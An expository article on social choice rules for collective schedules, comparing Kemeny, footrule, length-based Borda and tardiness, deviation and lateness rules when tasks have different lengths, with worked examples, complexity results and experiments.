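# Social choice axioms when the ranked items have lengths, costs or deadlines

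## The classic axioms, and what a length or cost adds

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one collective decision. One standard problem is how to merge rankings. Every voter ranks the same items, and a rule combines these rankings into one. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda began this work in eighteenth-century France. In the twentieth century, the economist Kenneth Arrow added a general method, which is to list the properties, or axioms, that a good rule should have and then find out which rules have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* judges this method to be more influential today than Arrow's famous theorem.

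The usual axioms suit items that differ only in name, such as candidates for an office. Many collective decisions concern items that also differ in size, such as tasks of different lengths or projects with different costs. *Collective Schedules* (Pascual, Rzadca and Skowron, 2018) shows why this matters with an example of two tasks, one very long and one very short, that must be done one after the other. If 55% of voters want the long task first and 45% want the short one first, majority rule puts the long task first.

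Suppose there are 100 voters, the long task takes 100 days and the short one takes one day. If the short task goes first, the long task finishes on day 101 instead of day 100, so the 55 voters who wanted the long task first each wait one extra day, for a total of 55 voter-days. If the long task goes first, the short task finishes on day 101 instead of day 1, so the other 45 voters each wait 100 extra days, for a total of 4,500 voter-days. The majority's order causes about eighty times as much delay. If the long task took twice as long, that delay would double to 9,000 voter-days, but the vote would still be 55 to 45.

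The argument assumes that everybody wants every task finished as early as possible. Durand and Pascual (2024), in *Collective schedules*, find this reasonable for public works but not for co-workers who share a series of tasks and have their own preferred dates. If finishing a task too early is as unwelcome as finishing it equally late, the asymmetry disappears. Whichever order wins, the losing voters have one task misplaced by 100 days and the other by one day, so majority voting is sensible again.

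Voters know the lengths when they fill in their ballots, so their preferred schedules can't be read as rankings by importance. Pascual and colleagues note that a voter may put a short task first while thinking the long one more important, because the short task delays the long one so little.

Public works are the standard application. A city that extends its metro or builds several cycle paths usually lacks the workers, machines and yearly budget to do everything at once, so it builds in phases, some much longer than others. A shared lecture theatre raises the same problem, since some events take a few hours and others several days. *Multiple attribute list aggregation with applications in collaborative playlist editing*, a journal article from March 2026, treats playlists and job schedules together. Voters approve tracks or jobs, and the finished list should also follow a desired trend in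 some attribute over time. In the scheduling cases, the whole order matters because every task eventually happens, whereas much research on rankings concentrates on the top few places.

### Ballots, rules and schedules

A *profile* is the collection of all voters' ballots, usually one ranking or one preferred schedule per voter. A *rule* maps every possible profile to a collective outcome, or to several tied ones. It needs to cover every profile because some axioms compare its outcomes on two different profiles.

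A *ranking* puts the items in order and contains nothing else. A *schedule* also gives each item a start time. In the basic model there is one machine or one crew, no task stops halfway, and there are no gaps between tasks. The order then determines all the times, so a voter can express a preferred schedule simply by listing the tasks. The *completion time* of a task is its own length plus the lengths of all tasks before it:

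C(x) = length of x + total length of the tasks before x

Three tasks *a*, *b* and *c* have lengths 2, 4 and 1. In the order *b*, *a*, *c*, task *b* finishes at time 4, *a* at 6 and *c* at 7. In the order *c*, *a*, *b*, task *c* finishes at time 1, *a* at 3 and *b* at 7.

### Two rules that use order alone

The Kemeny rule and the Spearman footrule both look for the ranking that lies closest to the ballots. They measure closeness differently. For a collective ranking R and a ballot V, the Kemeny rule uses the *swap distance*, also known as the Kendall tau distance:

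K(R, V) = number of pairs of items that R and V put in opposite orders

The footrule uses the distance between positions:

S(R, V) = sum over all items x of |position of x in R − position of x in V|

Each rule adds its distance over all voters and returns the ranking with the smallest total. The two can disagree with as few as three items. Suppose that one voter submits *abc*, two submit *acb* and two submit *bca*, a profile that Pascual and colleagues use for a related purpose. The totals for the six possible rankings are these:

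| Ranking | Total swap distance (Kemeny) | Total position distance (footrule) |
|---|---|---|
| *abc* | **6** | 12 |
| *acb* | 7 | **10** |
| *bac* | 7 | 14 |
| *bca* | 8 | 12 |
| *cab* | 8 | 16 |
| *cba* | 9 | 16 |

Kemeny returns *abc* and the footrule returns *acb*. They differ because Kemeny counts the two *bca* voters' preference for *b* over *c*, while the footrule puts both leading rankings at distance 4 from their ballots. Both rankings have *a* two places off. In *abc*, *b* and *c* are each one place off, while in *acb*, *c* is in the right place and *b* is two places off. These two ballots therefore don't affect the footrule's choice between *abc* and *acb*, and the other three voters decide it, two to one for *acb*.

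Durand (2026) notes in *Two NP-hard Extensions of the Spearman Footrule* that Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved that the position distance is at most twice the swap distance. The footrule's ranking therefore has at most twice the smallest possible total swap distance. This is useful because the Kemeny ranking is hard to compute. The problem is NP-hard even with four voters, meaning no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time. The footrule's ranking is easy to compute. With *n* items there are *n* slots, and the distance an item adds in a given slot does not depend on where the other items go, so a standard assignment algorithm finds the best arrangement. This independence holds only when all slots have the same size.

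Neither the Kemeny formula nor the footrule formula includes task lengths. In the example with one long and one short task, the Kemeny total is 45 with the long task first and 55 with the short task first. The footrule totals are 90 and 110. Both rules choose the order with the lower total, so they put the long task first however long it takes. Researchers have since developed length-weighted versions of both rules.

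### The axioms

A rule satisfies *anonymity* if it treats voters equally, so that the outcome stays the same when they exchange ballots. It satisfies *neutrality* if it treats items equally, so that swapping two items in every ballot swaps them in the outcome and changes nothing else. A rule that satisfies both must sometimes return a tie. With one ballot *ab* and one ballot *ba*, swapping the items produces the same pair of ballots, so neither order can win alone.

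*Pairwise unanimity* states that if every voter places *a* before *b*, so does the collective ranking. When voters choose a single winner instead, the corresponding idea is that a candidate should not win if every voter ranks the same rival higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example.

An outcome satisfies *outcome efficiency* if no other feasible outcome is at least as good for every voter and better for at least one. Applying this axiom requires a measure of how satisfied each voter is with each outcome, which the ballots do not provide. Ten tasks allow 3,628,800 schedules, far too many for a voter to rank. Researchers therefore work from each voter's one preferred schedule, for instance by adding up how much later each task finishes than it does in that schedule. A schedule that is efficient by one such measure may be inefficient by another.

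*Condorcet consistency* requires a rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of items, if one exists. In the five-voter profile above, three voters want *a* before *b*, three want *a* before *c* and three want *b* before *c*, so the majority ranking is *abc*. Kemeny returns this ranking, but the footrule does not. With the ballots *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, majorities want *a* before *b*, *b* before *c* and *c* before *a*. Because these preferences form a cycle, no ranking agrees with all of them, and the axiom does not constrain the rule.

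*Reinforcement* requires that if two separate groups of voters both get a certain outcome, the two groups voting together get it too. Any rule that minimises a sum over voters satisfies this, because an outcome with the lowest total in each group also has the lowest total in the combined group.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that the collective order of *a* and *b* depend only on how each voter orders *a* and *b*. The footrule violates it. In the five-voter profile, it places *c* before *b*. If the two *bca* voters submit *abc* instead, every voter still orders *b* and *c* as before, but the footrule now returns *abc*, which places *b* before *c*.

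"Pareto efficiency" and "consistency" each have two meanings in this literature. Pascual and colleagues define "Pareto efficiency" as pairwise unanimity, but they use "Pareto-optimal" to mean outcome efficiency when they describe earlier scheduling research. Durand and Pascual call the pairwise property "unanimity", and in Arrow's framework it is "weak Pareto". Pairwise unanimity and outcome efficiency are not equivalent when tasks have lengths, so a theorem about "Pareto efficiency" is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses. "Consistency" can mean reinforcement, which the footrule satisfies, or Condorcet consistency, which it does not.

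According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow regarded the conditions of his impossibility theorem as value judgments and accepted that it is sometimes undesirable for a rule to satisfy all of them. So when a rule breaks an axiom, the rule may be at fault, or the axiom may be wrong for the setting. The second possibility deserves more attention than usual when items differ in size.

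### Four kinds of quantity

Arrow allowed rules to use only each voter's ranking of the items. He excluded strength of preference on the ground that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Lengths allow comparisons that don't depend on voters' utilities. For example, we can tell from the schedules alone that one order delays a task by 100 days and another by one day. Adding up voter-days still involves a value judgment, because it treats a day's delay as equally bad for every voter and every task.

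Items can have at least four quantities, namely length, cost, importance and deadline, which work in different ways. For example, a cycle path might take eight months to build, cost €900,000, matter more to the city than a row of benches, and have to open before the school year starts.

The eight months are its *length*, which delays whatever follows. If a long task and a short one swap places in a schedule, the start times of all the tasks between them change too, while swapping two names in a ranking doesn't move the names between them.

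The €900,000 is the cycle path's *cost*, which uses up part of a budget. In participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money, the outcome is a set of projects whose total cost stays within a fixed limit, and their order doesn't matter. If the budget is €1 million, funding the cycle path leaves enough for one €100,000 playground, while rejecting it leaves enough for ten. An expensive project therefore excludes others, whereas a long task only delays them. Researchers must separately decide how to measure what a voter gains from a set of projects before they can define efficiency.

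The path's greater importance is a *weight*, which makes an error matter more. A rule might count every month of delay to the path three times and every month of delay to the benches once. The weight does not change how much time the path takes up in the timetable. Length and weight are easy to confuse because one number sometimes represents both. Durand points out that in a model by Ravi Kumar and Sergei Vassilvitskii, an item of weight 3 takes up three slots and also has its error multiplied by three. In research on collective schedules, tasks normally have equal importance and differ only in length.

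The start of the school year is a *deadline*, a date by which the item must be finished whatever the voters prefer. Tasks of equal length can have deadlines too, and *Ordering Collective Unit Tasks* (2024) studies time constraints on such tasks. Scheduling papers often use "due date" for the time when a task is completed in one voter's preferred schedule. Unlike a deadline as defined here, which is the same for everyone, this due date expresses a preference and varies from voter to voter.

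When all lengths or costs are equal, these problems reduce to older ones. If all tasks have length 1, a task's completion time is its position, so choosing a schedule is choosing a ranking. If every project costs €100,000 and the budget is €1 million, choosing projects amounts to electing a committee of ten. A scheduling rule must also handle tasks of equal length, so every impossibility result for rankings applies to it. For example, Arrow's theorem shows that with three or more items, any rule that accepts all profiles, always returns an ordering, and satisfies pairwise unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives must always follow the preferences of one particular voter.

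## How lengths enter the rules

Rules that take lengths into account start with each voter's one preferred schedule and use a formula to estimate how dissatisfied that voter would be with any other. Pascual and colleagues note that such extrapolation is common in social choice. In participatory budgeting, for example, voters usually name one set of projects, and all other sets are evaluated against it.

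The estimate ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose two residents both want the library finished before the swimming pool, one because of a slight preference and the other because the old library has closed. If the pool goes first, the formulas count the same loss for both.

If voters always prefer tasks to finish earlier, a voter loses only when a task finishes later than in the voter's own schedule. If voters have preferred dates, they also lose when a task finishes too early.

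### Length-based Borda scoring

In Borda's original method, a task earns one point from a ballot for every task placed after it. Pascual and colleagues replace the number of those tasks with their total length:

score(x) = sum over all ballots V of the total length of the tasks placed after x in V

The collective schedule then orders tasks from the highest score to the lowest. Since all ballots have the same total length, a task's score from each ballot is that total minus the task's completion time. Sorting by score is therefore the same as sorting by average preferred completion time. This gives short tasks a slight advantage, because they finish sooner than long tasks that start at the same time.

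The advantage can be too small to keep a short task from going last. Pascual and colleagues show this with two long tasks and a short one. Their example works if tasks *a* and *b* take 100 days each and task *s* takes one day. Of 100 voters, 38 submit *abs*, 38 submit *bas*, 12 submit *sab* and 12 submit *sba*. Tasks *a* and *b* score 5,076 each and *s* scores 4,800, so *s* goes last and finishes on day 201. Starting with *s* would have delayed each long task by only one day, and 24 voters wanted *s* first.

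### Tardiness, deviation and lateness

Scheduling theory offers another approach, which treats the completion times in a ballot as due dates and measures how far a schedule misses them. Let C(x, S) be the completion time of task x in schedule S, and C(x, V) its completion time in ballot V. Three of the standard measures are these:

- Tardiness: T(S, V) = sum over all tasks x of max(0, C(x, S) − C(x, V))
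- Deviation: D(S, V) = sum over all tasks x of |C(x, S) − C(x, V)|
- Lateness: L(S, V) = sum over all tasks x of (C(x, S) − C(x, V))

Tardiness counts only delays, deviation counts delays and early finishes equally, and lateness subtracts early finishes from delays. The total-tardiness, total-deviation and total-lateness rules each add up one measure over all voters and choose the schedule with the smallest total. In the example with 100 voters, total tardiness is 5,114 days if *s* goes first and 9,788 if it goes last, so the total-tardiness rule puts *s* first.

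Tardiness suits the setting where earlier is always better, and deviation suits the setting with preferred dates. Pascual and colleagues also see a use for deviation in the first setting, because a task that finishes earlier than a voter asked usually delays other tasks. The penalty for earliness then measures the priority wasted on that task.

Lateness looks like a reasonable compromise, but the total-lateness rule ignores the ballots completely. With *v* voters, the total is

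*v* × (sum over x of C(x, S)) − (sum over V and x of C(x, V))

The second part depends only on the ballots, so it is the same for every schedule. The rule therefore minimises the first part, the sum of the completion times, which does not depend on preferences. Suppose a schedule places a task of length *p* immediately before a shorter one of length *q*, starting at time *t*. Their completion times add up to 2*t* + 2*p* + *q*. Swapping the two tasks changes this sum to 2*t* + 2*q* + *p*, which is smaller by *p* − *q*. No other task moves, because the pair still takes up the same period. Any schedule with a longer task immediately before a shorter one can therefore be improved, so an optimal schedule must run the tasks from shortest to longest.

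The three measures are closely related. For any number z, |z| = 2 × max(0, z) − z. Applying this to the difference in completion times for every task and every voter gives

total deviation = 2 × total tardiness − total lateness

or, rearranged,

2 × total tardiness = total deviation + total lateness

Minimising total tardiness therefore means minimising the sum of total deviation and total lateness. Minimising deviation keeps the schedule close to the ballots, while minimising lateness puts short tasks first, whatever the ballots contain.

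### Length-weighted Kemeny

The Kemeny rule counts one unit for every pair of tasks that the schedule and a ballot put in opposite orders. Durand and Pascual replace this unit with a length:

K′(S, V) = sum, over all pairs where S places a before b and V places b before a, of the length of a

If a voter schedules *b* before *a* but the collective schedule puts *a* before *b*, then *b* is delayed by the length of *a*. The length-weighted Kemeny rule picks the schedule with the smallest sum of these delays over all voters.

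With only two tasks, this cost equals total tardiness. In the earlier example with 100 voters, a 100-day task and a one-day task, both measures give 4,500 voter-days if the long task goes first and 55 if the short task does, so both rules start with the short task. With more tasks, the rules can disagree, because a task may lose time to one task that moves ahead of it in a voter's preferred order and gain time from another that moves behind it. In total tardiness the gain offsets the delay, whereas length-weighted Kemeny counts only the delay. A schedule's total tardiness is therefore never greater than its length-weighted Kemeny cost.

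### One profile under every rule

Durand and Pascual illustrate their rule with three tasks and five voters. Tasks 1, 2 and 3 have lengths 2, 4 and 1. These are the ballots and the completion times they imply:

| Ballot | Voters | Task 1 finishes | Task 2 finishes | Task 3 finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,1,3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 1,2,3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 3,2,1 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

In the schedule 1,2,3, the tasks finish at times 2, 6 and 7. For each of the two voters who submitted 2,1,3, task 2 finishes two units late and task 1 four units early, so tardiness is 2, deviation is 6 and lateness is −2. For the voters who submitted 1,2,3, all three measures are zero. For the voter who submitted 3,2,1, task 2 is one unit late, task 3 is six late and task 1 is five early, so tardiness is 7, deviation is 12 and lateness is 2. Over all five voters, total tardiness is 2 × 2 + 7 = 11, total deviation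 is 2 × 6 + 12 = 24 and total lateness is 2 × (−2) + 2 = −2.

The same calculation for all six schedules gives these totals, with the smallest in each column in bold:

| Schedule | Kemeny | Length-weighted Kemeny | Total tardiness | Total deviation | Total lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,2,3 | 5 | **12** | **11** | 24 | −2 |
| 1,3,2 | 8 | **12** | 12 | 41 | −17 |
| 2,1,3 | **4** | 14 | 14 | **20** | 8 |
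| 2,3,1 | 7 | 16 | 16 | 29 | 3 |
| 3,1,2 | 11 | 14 | 12 | 46 | **−22** |
| 3,2,1 | 10 | 16 | 14 | 40 | −12 |

Three of the five voters want task 2 before task 1, and both plain Kemeny and total deviation follow this majority. Length-weighted Kemeny puts task 1 first because task 2 is twice as long. Putting task 2 first would make task 1 wait four units against the wishes of two voters, a penalty of 8, while putting task 1 first makes task 2 wait two units against the wishes of three voters, a penalty of 6. Total tardiness also puts task 1 first.

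Length-weighted Kemeny ties two best schedules that differ only in the order of tasks 2 and 3. Four voters want task 2 first and one wants task 3 first, but task 2 is four times as long, so either order has a penalty of 4. Total tardiness breaks the tie. For the voter who submitted 3,2,1, the schedule 1,2,3 delays task 2 by two units because task 1 now precedes it, but saves one unit because task 3 now follows it. Task 2 is therefore only one unit late for this voter, which lowers the total from 12 to 11.

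The total lateness rule returns the schedule 3,1,2, although no voter submitted it and four of the five wanted task 3 last. Length-based Borda scores tasks 1, 2 and 3 at 12, 10 and 6, so it returns 1,2,3. Ordinary Borda scores them at 6, 7 and 2, so it returns 2,1,3.

### When all tasks have the same length

If every task has length 1, the completion times are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and their sum is the same for every schedule. Total lateness is then always zero, so all schedules tie under the total-lateness rule. By the equation above, total deviation is twice total tardiness, which Pascual and colleagues show with a slightly longer proof. The total-deviation and total-tardiness rules therefore choose the same schedules, and both coincide with the Spearman footrule.

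The five ballots above show that task lengths can make the two rules choose different schedules. If all three tasks had length 1, the schedules 1,2,3 and 2,1,3 would tie for first place under both rules, each with a total deviation of 8 and a total tardiness of 4. With lengths 2, 4 and 1, total tardiness selects 1,2,3 and total deviation selects 2,1,3.

When all lengths are 1, length-weighted Kemeny becomes ordinary Kemeny and length-based Borda becomes ordinary Borda. Length-weighted Kemeny and total tardiness can still disagree in this case, because Kemeny and the footrule can disagree. A common length other than 1 multiplies every objective value by the same factor, so the choices do not change.

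### How hard the rules are to compute

Two of these rules only require sorting the tasks, by length for total lateness and by score for length-based Borda. The other rules require a search among all possible orders. Length-weighted Kemeny is NP-hard because it includes plain Kemeny as a special case.

For total tardiness and total deviation, the difficulty comes from the lengths. When all tasks are equally long, the assignment method that solves the footrule also works for these two rules, but it fails when lengths differ. (One proposition in Pascual and colleagues' paper lists the footrule as NP-hard for tasks of unit length. This is a slip, since another proposition in the same paper gives the fast method.)

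Pascual and colleagues proved that total tardiness is *strongly* NP-hard, meaning it stays hard even when all lengths are fairly small whole numbers. Du and Leung had already proved hardness for tardiness with arbitrary due dates, but their proof does not carry over directly because the due dates in a ballot must fit together in one schedule without gaps.

The new proof starts from 3-Partition, the problem of deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into groups of three with equal sums, which is known to be hard. Each number becomes the length of a task. The proof adds several one-unit tasks that all voters want at the same evenly spaced times. The best conceivable schedule keeps those times and fills the gaps exactly with the number tasks, which is possible only if the 3-Partition problem has a solution. Anyone who could quickly find the best schedule could therefore quickly solve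 3-Partition. The number of voters required equals the sum of the numbers.

Durand and Pascual proved the same kind of result for total deviation, again with many voters, which left open whether the problem is easy with only a few. In 2026, Durand showed that it is NP-hard even with three voters. So no method can be fast just because there are few voters, unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly.

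With two voters, total deviation is easy to minimize, because either ballot is an optimal schedule. Suppose one voter wants a task to finish at time 10 and the other at time 16. Any completion time from 10 to 16 gives a combined deviation of 6 for that task, and any other time gives more. Each ballot completes every task at one end of that task's range, so no schedule has a lower total deviation.

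With more voters, a single task's deviation is smallest when it finishes at the median of its preferred completion times. If the number of voters is even, any time between the two middle values is equally good. In Durand's proof for four voters, the number tasks can therefore finish anywhere within a stretch in the middle of the schedule. One-unit tasks that every voter wants at fixed times divide this stretch into equal gaps, so all tasks can reach their ideal times only if the number tasks fill the gaps exactly.

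With three voters, each task has a single ideal finishing time, and in Durand's construction too many of these times fall in the same place. Since the tasks cannot all finish at their ideal times, the proof has to calculate the unavoidable extra deviation. It makes the number tasks so long that any badly filled gap would add even more deviation. The four-voter proof also covers Kumar and Vassilvitskii's weighted footrule.

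Minimising the tardiness of the worst-off voter can be even harder than minimising total tardiness over all voters. Pascual and colleagues show that this maximum-tardiness rule is NP-hard even when all tasks have length 1, and that with unequal lengths it is NP-hard even for two voters. Their proof for two voters uses pairs of equally long tasks, and the voters disagree only about the order within each pair. Choosing an order for a pair delays one voter by the length of one task, so treating both voters equally means splitting a list of numbers into two halves with the same sum, which is also known to be hard.

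These results describe how computing time grows in the worst cases, but ballots with a dozen tasks are often manageable. Pascual and colleagues ran a standard optimisation program on a six-core computer. With 20 tasks and 5,000 voters, it took 23 seconds to minimise total tardiness and 20 minutes to minimise maximum tardiness. With 30 tasks, it did not finish within an hour. The researchers consider this performance satisfactory because people would struggle to rank dozens of tasks anyway.

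Total deviation is slower. Durand and Pascual solved cases with up to 15 tasks in under 30 minutes. For 12 tasks, they report these average times in seconds:

| Voters | Ballots | Total deviation | Length-weighted Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Random | 10.4 | 0.05 |
| 50 | Correlated | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 500 | Random | 104.1 | 4.6 |
| 500 | Correlated | 47.6 | 3.8 |

For larger cases, they suggest a shortcut that sorts the tasks by median preferred completion time, then swaps neighbouring tasks as long as this reduces the total deviation. Sorting alone gave schedules with about 6% more deviation than the optimum, and the swaps reduced this to less than 1%. With 10 tasks and 100 voters, the shortcut took 0.63 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for the exact method.

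However, sorting by medians has no worst-case guarantee. If slightly more than half of the voters want a certain long task early and the rest want it last, its median is early, and scheduling it early can delay many short tasks for nearly everyone. Durand and Pascual construct a profile of this kind, in which the deviation can be any number of times larger than necessary.

### What the experiments measured

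Pascual and colleagues tested total tardiness and maximum tardiness on ballots from PrefLib, a public collection of preference data. They used two sets of course choices from AGH, a university in Kraków, and a set of sushi rankings. They also generated two artificial sets, one under Impartial Culture, where all rankings are equally likely, and one under the Mallows model, where rankings cluster around a common one. For each set they drew task lengths at random, with a maximum of 10, 20 or 50, and repeated this 100 times.

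The shortest tasks came two to four places earlier on average than in schedules that ignored length. This confirms that lengths have a large effect, but its size may differ in practice because the people who ranked courses or sushi did not know the lengths, which the researchers assigned later. Real voters would know the lengths and might already have moved short tasks forward in their rankings.

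The researchers also measured how often the two rules conflict with the length-weighted Condorcet principle. Under this principle, *a* goes before *b* when the share of voters who want this is at least *a*'s length divided by the two lengths together. The last two columns give the average share of task pairs that each rule put in the wrong order by this standard:

| Ballots | Tasks | Voters | Total tardiness | Maximum tardiness |
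|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGH courses, first set | 9 | 146 | 6% | 15% |
| AGH courses, second set | 7 | 153 | 5% | 18% |
| Sushi | 10 | 5,000 | 7% | 24% |
| Impartial Culture | 10 | 500 | 3% | 8% |
| Mallows | 10 | 500 | 10% | 24% |

The table counts every pair that a schedule gets wrong, including cases where the pairwise verdicts form a cycle and every schedule must get at least one pair wrong. The principle requires a particular schedule only if some schedule satisfies it for every pair, so these percentages are not rates at which the rules break the axiom. The conflict also adds little delay, since a length-weighted Condorcet method that the researchers ran for comparison produced at most 3% more total tardiness than the minimum.

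The researchers used the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, to compare how evenly maximum tardiness and total tardiness spread tardiness among voters. Maximum tardiness produced more inequality in four of the five data sets and about the same in the fifth, even though it is meant to protect the worst-off voter. This is because it effectively ignores the tardiness of every other voter.

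Durand and Pascual had no real ballots about schedules, so they generated all their ballots. Half of the design was purely random. In the other half, voters tended to place tasks with greater general appeal earlier, so their ballots were correlated. Task lengths ranged from 1 to 10. They ran total deviation, total tardiness and length-weighted Kemeny on 300 cases and scored each schedule by the measures of all three rules.

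Total tardiness and length-weighted Kemeny gave similar results. With ten tasks and random ballots, the length-weighted Kemeny schedule had on average 2% more tardiness than the minimum, and with correlated ballots 0.1% more. The total-deviation schedule had 16% more with random ballots and 8% more with correlated ones. Total tardiness and length-weighted Kemeny produced 7% to 9% more deviation than the minimum. In these tests, the choice between the two settings (earlier is better, or the preferred date is best) therefore matters more than the choice between total tardiness and length-weighted Kemeny.

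Ties were rare. Total tardiness and total deviation each had a single best schedule in more than 99% of cases. Length-weighted Kemeny had one in about 90% of cases with 100 voters and 95% with 250.

Durand and Pascual also tested an axiom that applies only to items with lengths. It requires that a task not start later just because it has become shorter. They took 1,200 cases with 8 tasks and 50 voters, shortened one random task in each and ran the rules again. Total tardiness and length-weighted Kemeny never violated the axiom. Total deviation violated it in 102 cases, or 8.5%. The rate was 12.3% with random ballots and reached 18% when the tasks also had similar lengths.

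Neither pair of experiments measured how often the rules violate pairwise unanimity by reversing an order on which all voters agree.

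## When every voter agrees on the order of two items

Pairwise unanimity requires a rule to place *a* before *b* whenever every voter does. When all items have the same length, Kemeny and the footrule satisfy it, apart from a complication about ties. When lengths differ, total tardiness, total deviation and length-weighted Kemeny can all place *b* before *a*, even though following the unanimous order would overrule no voter on that pair.

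### The proof for equal lengths

Suppose all tasks have length 1 and every voter places *a* before *b*, but a schedule places *b* before *a*. Let *b* finish at time *s* and *a* at a later time *t*. Swapping the two tasks makes *a* finish at *s* and *b* at *t*, and no other task moves.

Consider a voter whose ballot has *a* finishing at time d(*a*) and *b* at a later time d(*b*). The differences between the schedule and this ballot are:

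- before the exchange: *s* − d(*b*) and *t* − d(*a*)
- after the exchange: *s* − d(*a*) and *t* − d(*b*)

Both pairs of numbers have the same sum, but the new numbers lie between the old ones. Each difference z adds max(0, z) to total tardiness and |z| to total deviation. Both functions are convex, so bringing two numbers closer together without changing their sum never increases the total. For example, suppose *s* = 2, *t* = 5 and a voter wants *a* at time 1 and *b* at time 4. Before the exchange, *b* is two units early and *a* is four units late, so tardiness is 4 and deviation is 6. Afterwards, each task is one unit late, so both measures are 2.

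Pascual and colleagues use this exchange to prove their result for total tardiness, and Durand and Pascual note that it also works for total deviation. However, the exchange sometimes leaves the total unchanged. Suppose two voters submit *abcd* and *cdab*. Both place *a* before *b*, and the smallest possible total tardiness is 4. Both ballots achieve it, but so does *cbad*, which places *b* before *a*. Durand and Pascual's definition of unanimity applies to every schedule that a rule returns, so total tardiness and total deviation fail it even here. The exchange proves only that at least one of the best schedules respects unanimity.

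Under Kemeny, however, no best ranking can contradict an order of two tasks that every voter shares. Exchanging *a* and *b* to match the voters' order removes one disagreement with every voter and never increases the number of disagreements about the tasks in between, so it always lowers the total swap distance.

This also gives a way to break ties under the other two rules, by choosing a schedule with the smallest total swap distance among those with the least tardiness or deviation. That schedule respects all unanimous pairs at once, because if it contradicted one, an exchange would produce an equally good schedule with a smaller swap distance.

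### What changes when lengths differ

Now let *a* and *b* have different lengths, and let the schedule run *b* first, then some other tasks, then *a*. After the exchange, *b* finishes exactly when *a* finished before. Everything earlier in the block changes:

- the first task of the block now finishes after the length of *a* instead of the length of *b*
- every task in between moves by the length of *a* minus the length of *b*

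If *a* takes ten days, *b* takes one day and there are twenty tasks between them, swapping the two to put *a* first delays each of the twenty by nine days. Those delays can outweigh whatever the voters gain from having *a* and *b* in the order they agree on. If *a* is the shorter task, the swap moves the tasks in between earlier, which cannot increase their total tardiness but can increase their total deviation.

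### Total tardiness

Pascual and colleagues give a small example in which total tardiness breaks unanimity. Tasks 1, 2 and 3 have lengths 20, 5 and 1. One voter submits 1,3,2 and the other submits 2,1,3, so both place task 1 before task 3. These are the tardiness figures for all six schedules:

| Schedule | Task 1 before task 3? | First voter | Second voter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,3,2 | yes | 0 | 21 | 21 |
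| 1,2,3 | yes | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 2,1,3 | yes | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2,3,1 | no | 6 | 1 | **7** |
| 3,1,2 | no | 1 | 21 | 22 |
| 3,2,1 | no | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The best schedule is 2,3,1, with a total of 7. The best schedule that respects unanimity is 2,1,3, with a total of 10.

Tasks 3 and 1 are neighbours in the best schedule, so exchanging them moves no other task. Task 1 then finishes one day earlier, which reduces each voter's tardiness by a day. Task 3 finishes 20 days later, on day 26 instead of day 6. That is when it finishes on the second voter's ballot, but it finishes on day 21 on the first voter's, so the first voter's tardiness increases by five days. With two days saved and five added, total tardiness rises by three days.

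The maximum-tardiness rule fails on the same ballots. Its best schedules are 2,3,1 and 3,2,1, in which the worse-off voter has a tardiness of 6. If task 1 must precede task 3, the worse-off voter has a tardiness of at least 10.

### Length-weighted Kemeny

Plain Kemeny respects unanimity, but Durand and Pascual show that the length-weighted version can violate it. Their counterexample has seven tasks: *a* has length 1, *b* has length 10, and the other five have length 2. Of 100 voters, 50 want the five tasks first, then *b*, then *a*. The other 50 want *b*, then *a*, then the five, so every voter places *b* before *a*.

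If the schedule respects this, the order with the lowest total penalty is the five tasks, then *b*, then *a*. It agrees completely with the first group. For each of the 50 voters in the second group, the five tasks of length 2 wrongly precede both *b* and *a*, which adds a penalty of 10 for *b* and 10 for *a*. The total is 50 × 20 = 1,000.

Moving *a* from the end to the beginning changes the total in three ways:

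- The second group no longer waits for the five tasks before *a*, which saves 50 × 10 = 500.
- The first group now has *a* ahead of the five tasks, which costs 50 × 5 = 250.
- All 100 voters now have *a* ahead of *b*, which costs 100 × 1 = 100.

The new total is 850, and Durand and Pascual report that no other schedule does as well. The voters are evenly divided about the five tasks, so their order relative to *a* and *b* depends on length. *a* is short enough to go before them, and *b* is long enough to go after them. This forms a cycle with the unanimous preference for *b* before *a*. Violating that preference adds the least to the total, because *a* delays *b* by only one unit.

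Three tasks of length 2 are enough for the example, instead of five. With *n* such tasks, moving *a* to the front lowers the score by 50*n* on those tasks and raises it by 100 on the unanimous pair. The two ballots from the tardiness example are also a counterexample for length-weighted Kemeny. The schedule 3,2,1 scores 8 by its measure, while 2,1,3, the lowest-scoring schedule with task 1 before task 3, scores 10.

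Length-weighted Kemeny can reverse two tasks whose order every voter agrees on, but only when at least one other task lies between them in its ranking. If the two tasks were adjacent, swapping them would restore the agreed order without affecting any other pair.

### Total deviation

Durand and Pascual's example for total deviation has three long tasks, *a*, *b* and *c*, of length 10, and two short ones, *d* and *e*, of length 1. There are 88 voters:

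| Ballot | Voters |
|---|---|
| *d, a, e, b, c* | 29 |
| *e, c, d, a, b* | 30 |
| *d, b, e, c, a* | 29 |

Every voter places *e* before *c*, but the only schedule with the lowest total deviation (3,096) is *d, c, e, a, b*, which places *c* before *e*. The best schedule that respects unanimity is *d, a, e, c, b*, with a total deviation of 3,118.

The short tasks explain most of this. Two-thirds of the voters want *d* to finish at time 1 and *e* at time 12, so these are the median times and give the least deviation. To keep *e* at time 12, exactly one long task must run between *d* and *e*. The long tasks then finish at times 11, 22 and 32, and only their order remains open. Their deviations, added over all voters, are:

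| Task | Finishing at 11 | Finishing at 22 | Finishing at 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 939 | **609** | 909 |
| *b* | 949 | 619 | **899** |
| *c* | **928** | 620 | 920 |

The bold figures add up to 2,436, and the two short tasks add 330 each, for a total deviation of 3,096. Task *c* fills the gap before *e* because it adds slightly less deviation there than *a* or *b* would. Swapping *c* and *e* directly would give *d, e, c, a, b*, with a deviation of 3,348, because *e* would then be ten units too early for 58 voters.

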